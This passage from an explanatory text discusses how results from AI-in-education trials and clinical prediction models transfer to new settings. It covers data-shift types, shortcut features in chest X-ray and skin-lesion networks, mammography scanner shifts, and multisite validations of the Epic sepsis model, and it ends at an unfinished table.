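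Their test also gives evidence of how many outcomes improved. In their example, three outcomes have p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.06. The test multiplies the smallest by three, the next by two and the last by one, then raises any result that is lower than the one before it to match. This gives 0.03, 0.08 and 0.08. At the usual 5% level, this is evidence of a positive effect on at least one outcome, but not on two or more.

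Activity and releases both rose in the coding study, so any outcome whose effect lies between those two effects also rose. The effect on how much users benefit from the software may lie outside that range. Downloads did not rise as much as releases, which suggests that some of the additional software had few users.

### What the 2026 guidelines ask researchers to report

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for trials that measure how access to AI affects people. Several of them would help a reader to judge whether a result carries over:

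- **People:** Define the target population separately from the sample, including its expertise and familiarity with AI, and report how well the two match.
- **Treatment:** Name the AI tool and the comparison in the title, and track how much each group actually used AI.
- **Outcome:** Choose one main measure of success before the trial starts, and tie it to the decision that the trial is meant to inform.
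- **Context:** Describe the location, supervision and technical infrastructure, and state where readers should not apply the findings.

The guidelines also include a template for stating a result. Applied to Sierra Leone, it would give roughly this statement: in grade 7 and 8 maths classes at 12 schools, assignment to teacher-led Gemini lessons raised test scores by 0.26 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.49) over eight weeks, compared with usual lessons. Any wider claim needs more evidence. A summary of the mammography trial in this form would have to mention the two radiologists, which would alert readers in countries with single reading to the problem.

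To let others adjust a trial's results for a new setting, researchers should share anonymised records of individual participants. The weighting and outcome-modelling methods require these records, and a description of the setting can't replace them. Researchers should also collect data on skill and AI experience before assigning participants to groups, since those characteristics are the most likely to change the effect.

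The guidelines set a strict threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, with some flexibility for very large trials and direct replications. The main Sierra Leone result, at p = 0.029, does not meet it. Testing whether an effect differs between two groups takes about four times as many participants as testing the overall effect, so many trials will be too small to show who benefits. According to the guidelines themselves, nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

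### When the tool changes after the trial

AI tools can change during a trial. In Sierra Leone, Gemini 2.5 Pro ran for the first six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three. Every class switched at the same time and took the final test after the switch, so the result combines the effects of both models. If each week contributed equally, a gain of 0.26 could mean that both models worked equally well. It could also mean that only the older model worked and would have produced a gain of 0.39 if used throughout, or that only the newer one worked and would have produced 0.77.

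Google and Fab AI deliberately allowed the update because ordinary classrooms would also have received it. The guidelines recommend fixing the model version to make clear what caused the result, but the company may have replaced that version by the time anyone reads the study. In *Knowledge Decays*, Munger (2019) uses the term "temporal validity" for whether findings hold at a later time, and argues that findings can go out of date quickly when their subject changes fast.

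In Egami and Hartman's terms, a new version of an AI tool is a difference in treatment, so reweighting can't correct for it. Testing several versions would help if the next version's effect were likely to fall within the range of effects already observed. The effect of a much more capable model may well fall above or below that range.

Some changes to a tool may have little effect on how students use it. In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically on the exercise page, where students previously had to click an icon. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students sent messages. After the trial's teaching period ended, Khan Academy introduced a broader redesign that activates the tutor throughout practice. Schools that adopt Khanmigo now get a version that the trial did not test, and the earlier change is only weak evidence about how students will respond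 to the redesign.

A company can compare two versions of a tool without a new trial by running both on the same live requests and showing users only the current version's answers. Chou and colleagues recommend this "shadow" evaluation for comparing quality, safety and cost. It can show whether a new tutor makes fewer mistakes in algebra, but not whether students will ask it more questions. Chou and colleagues also point out that people who had a bad experience with an early version may not come back after it improves. A school whose students gave up on last year's tutor could therefore benefit less from the new version than a school using the tutor for the first time, even if the students are otherwise alike.

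## Why prediction models lose accuracy at a new hospital

A prediction model can improve its predictions with any correlation that also holds for new patients, whereas researchers estimating a treatment's effect have to separate that effect from whatever merely accompanies the treatment. Van Amsterdam gives the example of yellow fingers as a predictor of lung cancer. Smoking both stains fingers and causes cancer, so the stains help predict cancer even though cleaning them off wouldn't prevent it. They would be less informative in a town where many people work with dyes.

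Many correlations in medical data come from how a hospital works rather than from the disease. Staff decide who gets a scan, on which machine, how often to repeat a blood test and which drug to start, based partly on how ill a patient looks. A model can predict well from the data these decisions produce, then lose accuracy at a hospital where staff decide differently.

### Four types of shift

A shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it later receives. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes four basic types, where X is the model's inputs and Y is the outcome.

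| Type | What differs | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each kind of input is | The risk for given inputs | A model built on younger patients is used on older ones |
| Label shift | How common the outcome is | The inputs for a given outcome | A disease is more common but has the same symptoms |
| Concept shift | The risk for given inputs | How common each kind of input is | A new treatment changes the outcomes of similar patients |
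| Anti-causal feature shift | The inputs for a given outcome | How common the outcome is | A different scanner produces different images of the same disease |

Under covariate shift, a model that gives the right risk for every kind of patient needs no changes. A short calculation is enough to correct for label shift. The other two types of shift change the relation between inputs and outcome, so adjusting for them usually requires new outcome data or a correction to the measurements.

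Butler and colleagues think these types occur together more often than not in healthcare. For example, if one town has more smokers than another, yellow fingers and lung cancer are both more common there, and the risk of cancer among people with yellow fingers also differs between the towns.

### One pattern, several causes

The four types describe statistical patterns, and the same pattern can have different causes. Butler and colleagues give a fictional example of a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The inputs have a different distribution there, so investigators reweight the data as they would for covariate shift, but this barely helps. They later find that the hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the right fix is to recalibrate the measurements.

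The wrong repair can also do harm. Suppose an AI system reads mammograms in a screening programme where 1% of women have cancer. It flags 90% of the women with cancer and 5% of the others, or 5.9% of all women. At a second site it flags 13.5%. There are at least two possible explanations:

- **More cancer.** Doctors send women with symptoms to this site, so 10% have cancer. The AI works as well as before.
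- **A new scanner.** Only 1% have cancer, but the scanner makes healthy tissue look suspicious, so the AI flags 12.7% of healthy women.

If the scanner is the cause, the site could reasonably raise the AI's threshold until it flags 5.9% of women again. If the cause is more cancer, the same change would be dangerous, because 100 of every 1,000 women would have cancer and the AI would flag only 59 women in total. It would miss at least 41 cancers instead of 10. The site has to check its referrals and equipment before it changes the threshold.

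To help with this search, Butler and colleagues group shifts by where they come from:

- **Population:** Patients differ in age, illness or access to care. A model built on hospital patients may give the wrong risks in general practice, where people are usually at an earlier stage of disease.
- **Exposure, selection and observation:** Institutions differ in whom they treat and admit, and in how they measure things. One clinic weighs its patients, for example, while another asks them what they weigh.
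- **Definition:** The same term comes to mean something else. When the criteria for sepsis changed from Sepsis-2 to Sepsis-3, the emphasis moved from inflammation to organ dysfunction, so different patients counted as cases.

These groups overlap, and Butler and colleagues don't claim the list is complete. Selection is probably the hardest source to notice, because the patients who would reveal it are missing from the records. In one example from the paper, a specialist hospital admits only very sick people. Heart failure and asthma are unrelated in the general population, but both can lead to admission. A heart patient without asthma must have had severe heart failure to be admitted, so asthma appears to protect patients against readmission for heart failure. A model that learned this association would underestimate the risk for people with asthma at a community hospital that admits patients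 more freely.

### Predicting from causes and from consequences

When the mix of patients changes, prognostic models, which mostly predict from causes, tend to keep their calibration, while diagnostic models, which mostly predict from consequences, tend to keep their discrimination. The reason is that different probabilities carry over. van Amsterdam defines a change in case mix as a change in how common the causes are, while the process that turns causes into effects stays the same. In a selection diagram, the S node therefore points only to the cause:

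- **Prognosis (S → X → Y):** A diabetes clinic has more patients at high risk of a heart attack than a general practice, but people with the same age and diabetes status have the same risk in both. P(Y | X) carries over.
- **Diagnosis (S → Y → X):** A specialist stroke centre sees more strokes than an ordinary hospital, but strokes look the same on a scan in both. P(X | Y) carries over.

Calibration measures how closely predicted risks match P(Y | X), whereas discrimination depends on the distribution of scores among cases and non-cases, and therefore on P(X | Y). A prognostic model's AUROC tends to rise when patients' risks are more spread out and fall when they are more alike.

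If a prognostic model's AUROC falls at a new hospital, the patients there may simply be more alike, and refitting the model may not help. If its predicted risks no longer match outcomes, something other than the mix of measured patient characteristics has probably changed. A hospital using a diagnostic model should expect to recalibrate it and should investigate a fall in AUROC.

The result for prognosis assumes that the model was perfectly calibrated for every kind of patient at the source, and that the source included every kind of patient found at the target. If a model overestimates risk in older people, its average calibration will get worse at a hospital with more of them.

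Few real models fit either pattern exactly. Van Amsterdam notes that many diagnostic models include causes of disease, such as age, and that reviews find their sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence. In the yellow-fingers case, where S points to smoking, neither P(Y | X) nor P(X | Y) stays the same in the new setting.

### Correcting a risk for a different prevalence

When label shift is the only difference, a hospital can correct a diagnostic model's risks without retraining it. The calculation uses odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. A patient's scan or symptoms multiply the odds of disease by a factor that depends only on P(X | Y), which is the same in both settings. The hospital therefore only has to replace the old prevalence, p, with its own, p*:

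new odds = old odds × [p*/(1 − p*)] ÷ [p/(1 − p)]

Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% risk of having a disease. That disease affected 10% of patients where the model was developed and affects 3% at the new hospital.

1. A risk of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.
2. The prevalence odds are 0.1/0.9 = 0.111 at the source and 0.03/0.97 = 0.031 at the target. The target's odds are 0.278 times the source's.
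3. The patient's new odds are 0.25 × 0.278 = 0.0696.
4. The corrected risk is 0.0696/1.0696 = 6.5%.

| Model's original risk | Corrected risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 6.5% |
| 50% | 21.8% |
| 80% | 52.7% |

The correction keeps patients in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same, but it changes who should get treatment. If doctors want to act when the true risk is at least 20%, they should act on uncorrected scores of about 47% or more.

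The same correction would be a mistake if the disease were rarer only because the new hospital's patients were younger, and the model already used age as a predictor. The original 20% would then be right, and the hospital would understate the patient's risk by a factor of three. As with the Alzheimer's marker, the hospital can't tell from prevalence alone which risk is right.

### Marks that identify the hospital

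Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran one of the first tests of whether image-reading networks work at other hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, they trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). According to labels derived from radiologists' reports, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images showed pneumonia.

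The network's AUROC was 0.931 on new images from both hospitals combined, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. On images from a third institution, in Indiana, it was 0.815. Much of the combined score came from telling the two hospitals apart. Ranking the images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gave an AUROC of 0.861.

A second network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of images from these two sources. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but the network could also identify the hospital from most other regions alone.

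Zech and colleagues then varied how unevenly pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. Each new dataset had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai and the NIH | AUROC on both hospitals together | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As recognising the hospital became more useful, the network appeared to perform better on the combined data but not on the Indiana images. Its performance in Indiana appeared to decline, but this is uncertain because those images included only 39 cases of pneumonia. The gap between its performance on the two datasets clearly grew.

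Part of the difference in pneumonia rates came from definitions, because images at Mount Sinai were labeled positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Training a model for a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could always distinguish ward images from emergency department images because the departments used different manufacturers' machines, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

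Doctors can also add marks that a model learns to associate with disease. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a melanoma-detection network already approved as a medical device in Europe. According to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis* (2019), surgical ink next to harmless moles raised the network's melanoma scores and produced more false alarms. A likely reason is that doctors tend to mark the moles that worry them, so ink appears more often with cancer in training images. At a clinic that marks every mole, ink would not help predict cancer.

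Later researchers have not always removed such images. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* kept them because every lesion in its data was a melanoma that needed removal, though it acknowledged that doctors might outline thicker melanomas more often. Butler and colleagues suggest digitally erasing the marks, or training on images from several sites with different marking habits, so that the model relies on the skin instead.

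### Scanners and software in mammography

Differences between scanners can make a model's decision threshold unsuitable even if the model still ranks patients well. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) found that a software upgrade on mammography machines roughly tripled the share of women that a commercial AI system would have recalled for more tests. Adjusting the threshold reduced that share from 47.7% to 13.0%. With a separate threshold for each software version, the AI would have recalled 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found.

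*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) describes a correction that needs no outcome data. It matches the distribution of scores on the new scanner to that on the old one, so a score at the 90th percentile on the new scanner becomes the old scanner's 90th-percentile score. On one unfamiliar scanner, this raised the sum of sensitivity and specificity from about 1.30 to 1.65. As few as 250 new cases were enough to make the correction.

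The method assumes that cancer is about equally common among women imaged on each scanner and that the model's AUROC has not changed. In the earlier example, it would have caused the model to miss many of the cancers at the site where 10% of women had cancer. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore warn against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear.

Recent systems still have this problem. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography AI at 12 screening sites in London without letting it influence care. They had set its thresholds using images that were several years old. In the first weeks, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After the researchers adjusted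 the thresholds, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. Its AUROC was 0.98 in both the old and the new data, so checking discrimination alone would have missed the problem.

A newer scanner was probably one cause. In the older images, the AI recalled 10.9% of women scanned on one manufacturer's newer model and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor. Kelly and colleagues also found that human readers had become more selective and that the mix of cases had changed during the study. They expect new thresholds to be enough for moderate shifts, but large changes in imaging may require retraining.

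*The impact of updated imaging software*, a study of breast ultrasound, found that some models worked across old and new software while others generalised poorly. Hospitals also need to know which settings their machines use. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, used routine quality-control images to look for differences in image acquisition and processing across the United Kingdom. Such an audit can show, before an AI system goes live, where it might receive images unlike those it was trained on.

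### Treatments and tests as predictors

A model can learn to detect a treatment instead of the condition being treated. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues note that tubes often appear in the NIH images labelled as showing a collapsed lung. A network trained on these images may learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. It could then miss collapsed lungs in emergency department patients who haven't been treated yet. Doctors at other hospitals also insert chest tubes, so testing the network there might not reveal the problem unless the test used images taken before treatment.

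Treatment policies also differ between sites. Butler and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that predicts severe dementia within two years, partly from whether a patient takes the drug donepezil. If the model was developed at a clinic that prescribes the drug only for advanced symptoms, it would treat a prescription as a sign that severe dementia is near. At a clinic that prescribes the drug at the first symptoms, the model's risk estimates would be far too high for many patients. The developers could leave the prescription out and rely on a blood or spinal-fluid marker, or adjust for the new clinic's policy if they had data from that clinic.

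Even the decision to order a test is informative, because doctors test patients more often when they are worried. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) studied this in 31,692 intensive-care patients at one hospital, using models that predicted later survival from laboratory tests in the first 24 hours. Patients who came in at the weekend and went on to do well had fewer kinds of test than similar weekday patients, so the same test record could mean something different at the weekend than on a weekday.

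The researchers trained one set of models on weekday patients and another on an equal number of weekend patients, then tested both on weekend patients. The difference in accuracy is the accuracy lost by moving a model from weekdays to weekends. They measured accuracy with the C-index, which is similar to AUROC but takes survival times into account.

| How the model treated test ordering | Average loss in C-index |
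|---|---|
| Ignored which tests were missing and when staff ordered them | 0.016 |
| Used the number of tests as an input | 0.017 |
| Used missing tests and the time between tests as inputs | 0.011 |
| Used those inputs and also learned to predict future tests | 0.011 |

Discarding ordering patterns, which developers often do in the hope of making a model more transportable, did not help in this experiment. One reason may be that the patterns still influence the model after they are deleted from its inputs, because results exist only for tests that someone ordered and the missing values have to be filled in. However, the differences in the table are small compared with their uncertainty, and weekends at one hospital are a milder change than a move to another hospital. The experiment gives little reason to prefer one of these models, but it counts against assuming that a model without ordering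 data will transfer better.

### What a causal diagram can miss

Butler and colleagues recommend that developers first state what the model should predict and where people will use it. Developers should then draw a diagram of how the data arise, check which inputs will remain reliable, and choose a repair that the hospital has the data and resources to carry out. The paper applies this process to skin cancer, dementia and heart failure, but it doesn't test whether models built this way transfer better.

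The framework also depends on someone identifying the shift and describing it mathematically. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that causal diagrams of real systems are often wrong or incomplete, and that changes in workflow, policy targets or professional norms may matter just as much as changes that are easier to draw. For example, someone drawing a diagram for the London mammography study could easily add a new scanner, but might not think to include a gradual change in what radiologists consider worth recalling a patient for.

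## Sepsis alerts moved between hospitals

Researchers have tested one family of sepsis models at about 30 US hospitals. Epic Systems supplies the models with its electronic health record software, which more than half of US hospitals and health systems use. In 2021, 170 Epic customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, used version 1. Epic released version 2 in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

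Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model is a logistic regression that gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. Epic developed it on pooled data from three health care organisations. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

### The dispute over version 1

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at their medical centre, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all patients but only 33% of those with sepsis, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis.

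Epic and the University of Michigan team defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. Epic also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised might therefore not count as a case, so missing it would not lower the model's measured accuracy. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh considered Epic's definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful, though he did not think its analysis was wrong.

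Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning that should come before deployment and had used a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms. But version 1 had fixed coefficients, and changing the threshold doesn't affect the AUROC. Epic also cited a preprint from the University of Colorado's health system, which, according to MedCity News (2021), found the model more accurate than the early warning score already used there. The model could still have had a low AUROC if the older score was worse.

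### Predicting what doctors already suspect

Version 1 uses antibiotic orders as a predictor. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics. The order pushes the patient's score over the threshold at 10:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 10:55. An ordinary evaluation would count this as a correct prediction made 40 minutes early, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage.

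In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model's score depended on which of its predictions were counted. They scored the same model three times on the same 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations, counting fewer of its predictions each time.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
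| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before any order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the bottom row, the model did no better than picking patients at random. Its PPV was 5%, and 4.9% of patients had sepsis. Jenna Wiens, the study's senior researcher, said in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that her team suspected some inputs encode clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis.

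Part of the fall would occur with any model, because hospitals have less information about a patient early in the stay. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they excluded predictions made after the first order. The Epic model's AUROC fell by 0.15, so perhaps 0.06 of that fall came from the model's reliance on what staff did.

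In the top row, which counts every prediction, the AUROC at Michigan was higher than the range Epic had reported. Much of the gap between 0.83 and 0.63 in the 2021 dispute could therefore come from how each side defined and timed sepsis, rather than from anything unusual about Michigan's patients.

### Version 1 at other hospitals

Differences between hospitals affect the alert's performance even when the definition of sepsis stays the same. Wong and colleagues ran version 1 in the background at four health systems, using one definition, and its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

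A 2023 study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine networked hospitals looked for a pattern in this variation. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that version 1 did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients.

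*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston. At the threshold of 6 used in Michigan, staff saw alerts on 5% of visits. The alert caught 14.7% of cases within six hours, with a PPV of 7.6%. Counting sepsis at any time during the stay raised the PPV to 31.4%. However, half of the alerts for sepsis patients came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero.

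Ostermayer and colleagues think their patients, 59% of them Hispanic and 26% Black, probably differed from the patients Epic used to develop the alert. They did not compare the alert's accuracy between racial groups. Wong and colleagues did so for version 2 and found no major differences beyond those expected from each group's rate of sepsis.

These studies concern the alert's accuracy, but evidence on its effects is mixed. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a study in which patients got antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital when doctors received the alerts. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

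### Version 2 at four health systems

Version 2 replaces the regression with a large set of decision trees, and hospitals can fine-tune it on their own past patients. All four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study did so before they switched it on. The study covered 227,091 encounters and used the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection (a culture and antibiotics) and new organ dysfunction. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score cutoff that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

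| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that threshold | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV at that threshold | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
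| Median stay in days | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Version 2 was more accurate than version 1 at every site. It also depended less on clinicians' suspicions, since its AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. But false alarms remained common, and staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours.

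Even after fine-tuning, the same score did not mean the same thing at both hospitals. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. If Emory had used Michigan's threshold of 14, it would have caught more cases but raised more false alarms.

### Does prevalence explain the differences?

Sepsis was more than three times as common in Oregon as at MetroHealth, and PPV depends on prevalence. If the sites differed only in how common sepsis was (label shift), a threshold that caught 60% of cases would have the same specificity at every site. We can test this by applying Michigan's figures to 10,000 encounters at MetroHealth:

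1. At an incidence of 1.8%, 180 patients have sepsis and 9,820 do not.
2. With a sensitivity of 0.60, the model flags 108 of the 180.
3. With a specificity of 0.83, it also flags 17% of the 9,820, or 1,669 people.
4. The PPV is 108/(108 + 1,669), or about 6%.

The observed PPV was 20%, which means about 430 false alarms instead of 1,669. The same calculation fails for the other two sites.

| Site | PPV if only prevalence differed from Michigan | Observed PPV |
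|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 19% | 26% |
| Emory | 11% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 6% | 20% |

Prevalence alone therefore does not explain the differences. It would have made the PPV lower at MetroHealth than at Michigan, but the observed PPV was higher. The AUROCs also differed, and label shift would have left them equal, even if each site had fine-tuned the model to its own prevalence.

Wong and colleagues suggest three other causes:

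- **Where sepsis begins.** Sepsis that patients bring with them from outside is probably easier to predict than sepsis that develops in hospital. More of the cases at Emory and MetroHealth began in the emergency department.
- **How complex the patients are.** The Michigan and Oregon data came only from tertiary centres, which treat the most complicated cases. Emory's included community hospitals, and MetroHealth is a safety net hospital.
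- **How fast the laboratory works.** The model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so the study left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, 15% in Oregon, 10% at Emory and 20% at MetroHealth.

The laboratory explanation fits the results least well, because MetroHealth lost twice the share of cases that Emory did and still had the higher AUROC. The other two explanations are hard to tell apart with only four sites, since the tertiary centres also had more sepsis that began in hospital. Fine-tuning may also have worked better at some sites than at others, but no site tested the model without it.

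*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much the mix of patients can affect a model's AUROC. The study tested a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, without showing its scores to staff. The AUROC was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those admitted from the emergency department. Two-thirds of the patients had gone home from the emergency department, and including patients who are easy to rank below someone with sepsis, such as those with a sprained ankle, raises the AUROC. The median stay at Emory and MetroHealth was about five hours, so many of their patients were probably easy to rank too.

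The signs of sepsis also vary within a hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) compared nine services at one institution. In the emergency department, 95% of the clinical variables were statistically significantly associated with sepsis, compared with 38% in intensive care. Differences in patient numbers may explain some of that gap, because smaller samples produce fewer significant results. Lactate was the only variable associated with sepsis in all nine services.

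### One model under three definitions

Dutta and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how much the definition of sepsis affects a model's apparent accuracy. They applied Sepsis-3, which they had used to train the model, and two other definitions. SEP-1, which Medicare uses for quality reporting, requires signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction. The Adult Sepsis Event, which the CDC uses for surveillance, requires sustained antibiotic treatment with organ dysfunction. The PPVs and warning times below are for thresholds that balance sensitivity against specificity.

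| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The hospitals, patients and model were the same in every row, yet the AUROC varied by 0.09, almost as much as the 0.10 difference between Michigan and MetroHealth under a single definition. A hospital comparing its own AUROC with a published one needs to check that both use the same definition. A higher AUROC also doesn't guarantee that a larger share of alerts will be correct, since SEP-1 had the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Sepsis-3.

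Dutta and colleagues found little sign of label leakage from antibiotics and blood cultures. For Sepsis-3, however, the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order. Accuracy might therefore differ at a hospital where doctors order lactate tests at a different stage.

Results also depend on whether researchers count patients or predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2, without local training, on 31,951 hospitalizations at the three Tufts hospitals in the Boston area. Using each patient's highest score, they found an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%. When they instead tested, hour by hour, whether a patient's recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to 4%, or 24 false alerts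 for every true one.

Mass General Brigham's locally trained model had an AUROC of 0.84 for individual predictions over the same eight hours. Local training may not explain the whole difference, because the AUROCs were calculated differently. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them. A single AUROC for all hours together can also rise if a model gives higher scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis occurs.

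### A US model in Berlin

In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), researchers trained a neural network on a large US intensive-care dataset and applied it, without retraining, to 40,132 stays in eight intensive care units in Berlin. Its AUROC for predicting sepsis within six hours was 0.84 on US patients and 0.67 in Berlin. At a threshold that caught 80% of cases, patients without sepsis set off 0.25 alarms an hour in the US data and 0.55 in Berlin.

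Sepsis was also defined differently in the Berlin data. Sepsis-3 normally identifies a suspected infection from antibiotics together with a culture, but the Berlin data had no culture results, so the researchers instead required at least three days of antibiotics. Only 74% of the US sepsis patients had received antibiotics for that long, so about a quarter might not have counted as cases under the Berlin rule. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore come from the different definition, though the study doesn't show how much.

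Sepsis was almost twice as common in Berlin, at 10.3% of stays compared with 5.6%. The researchers reject this as the explanation because AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence. They list several other possibilities:

- different patients and noisier labels
- different timing and frequency of laboratory tests
- delays in documentation
- differences in when staff start antibiotics or fluids
- inputs that recorded which measurements were missing

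In Berlin, 43% of patients were recorded as receiving drugs to raise their blood pressure, compared with 13% in the US data. The hospitals may have treated patients differently, or only recorded treatment differently.

The size of the drop also depended on how the researchers scored patients without sepsis. They normally counted every hour up to discharge, or up to seven days. The final hours are easy to classify because patients about to leave are usually stable. Including them raised the model's score much more in the US data than in the Berlin data. When the researchers instead ended each of these records at a time matched to a sepsis patient's onset, the drop shrank from 0.17 to 0.11. In their earlier work, similar models had lost 0.07 and 0.09 on two other European datasets and 0.10 on another American one, so accuracy also fell between datasets from the same country.

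### Sepsis Watch

Some models keep a high AUROC at a new site. Duke University Hospital built Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system that updates patients' risk scores every hour, for its emergency department. In 2025, Valan, Eaton and colleagues tested it on 205,005 encounters at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio (*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*). The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at Summa's four emergency departments.

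This is a success, since the new sites were community departments and two were not attached to a hospital. But the model moved only between emergency departments, where sepsis is generally easier to predict than on the wards, and the test covered only the first 36 hours of each encounter. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity, was only 0.177 to 0.252. Despite the high AUROC, most alerts would be false at many thresholds.

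### Where the settings differed

A selection diagram can show where each of these results might come from. Patients' ages and other illnesses affect whether they develop sepsis, and all three affect their vital signs and test results. Staff respond by ordering cultures, antibiotics and more tests. The models calculate their scores from patients' characteristics, measurements and, in some cases, orders. The recorded sepsis label depends on the measurements, the orders and the definition of sepsis used.

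| Observed result | Where S would point | Known or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
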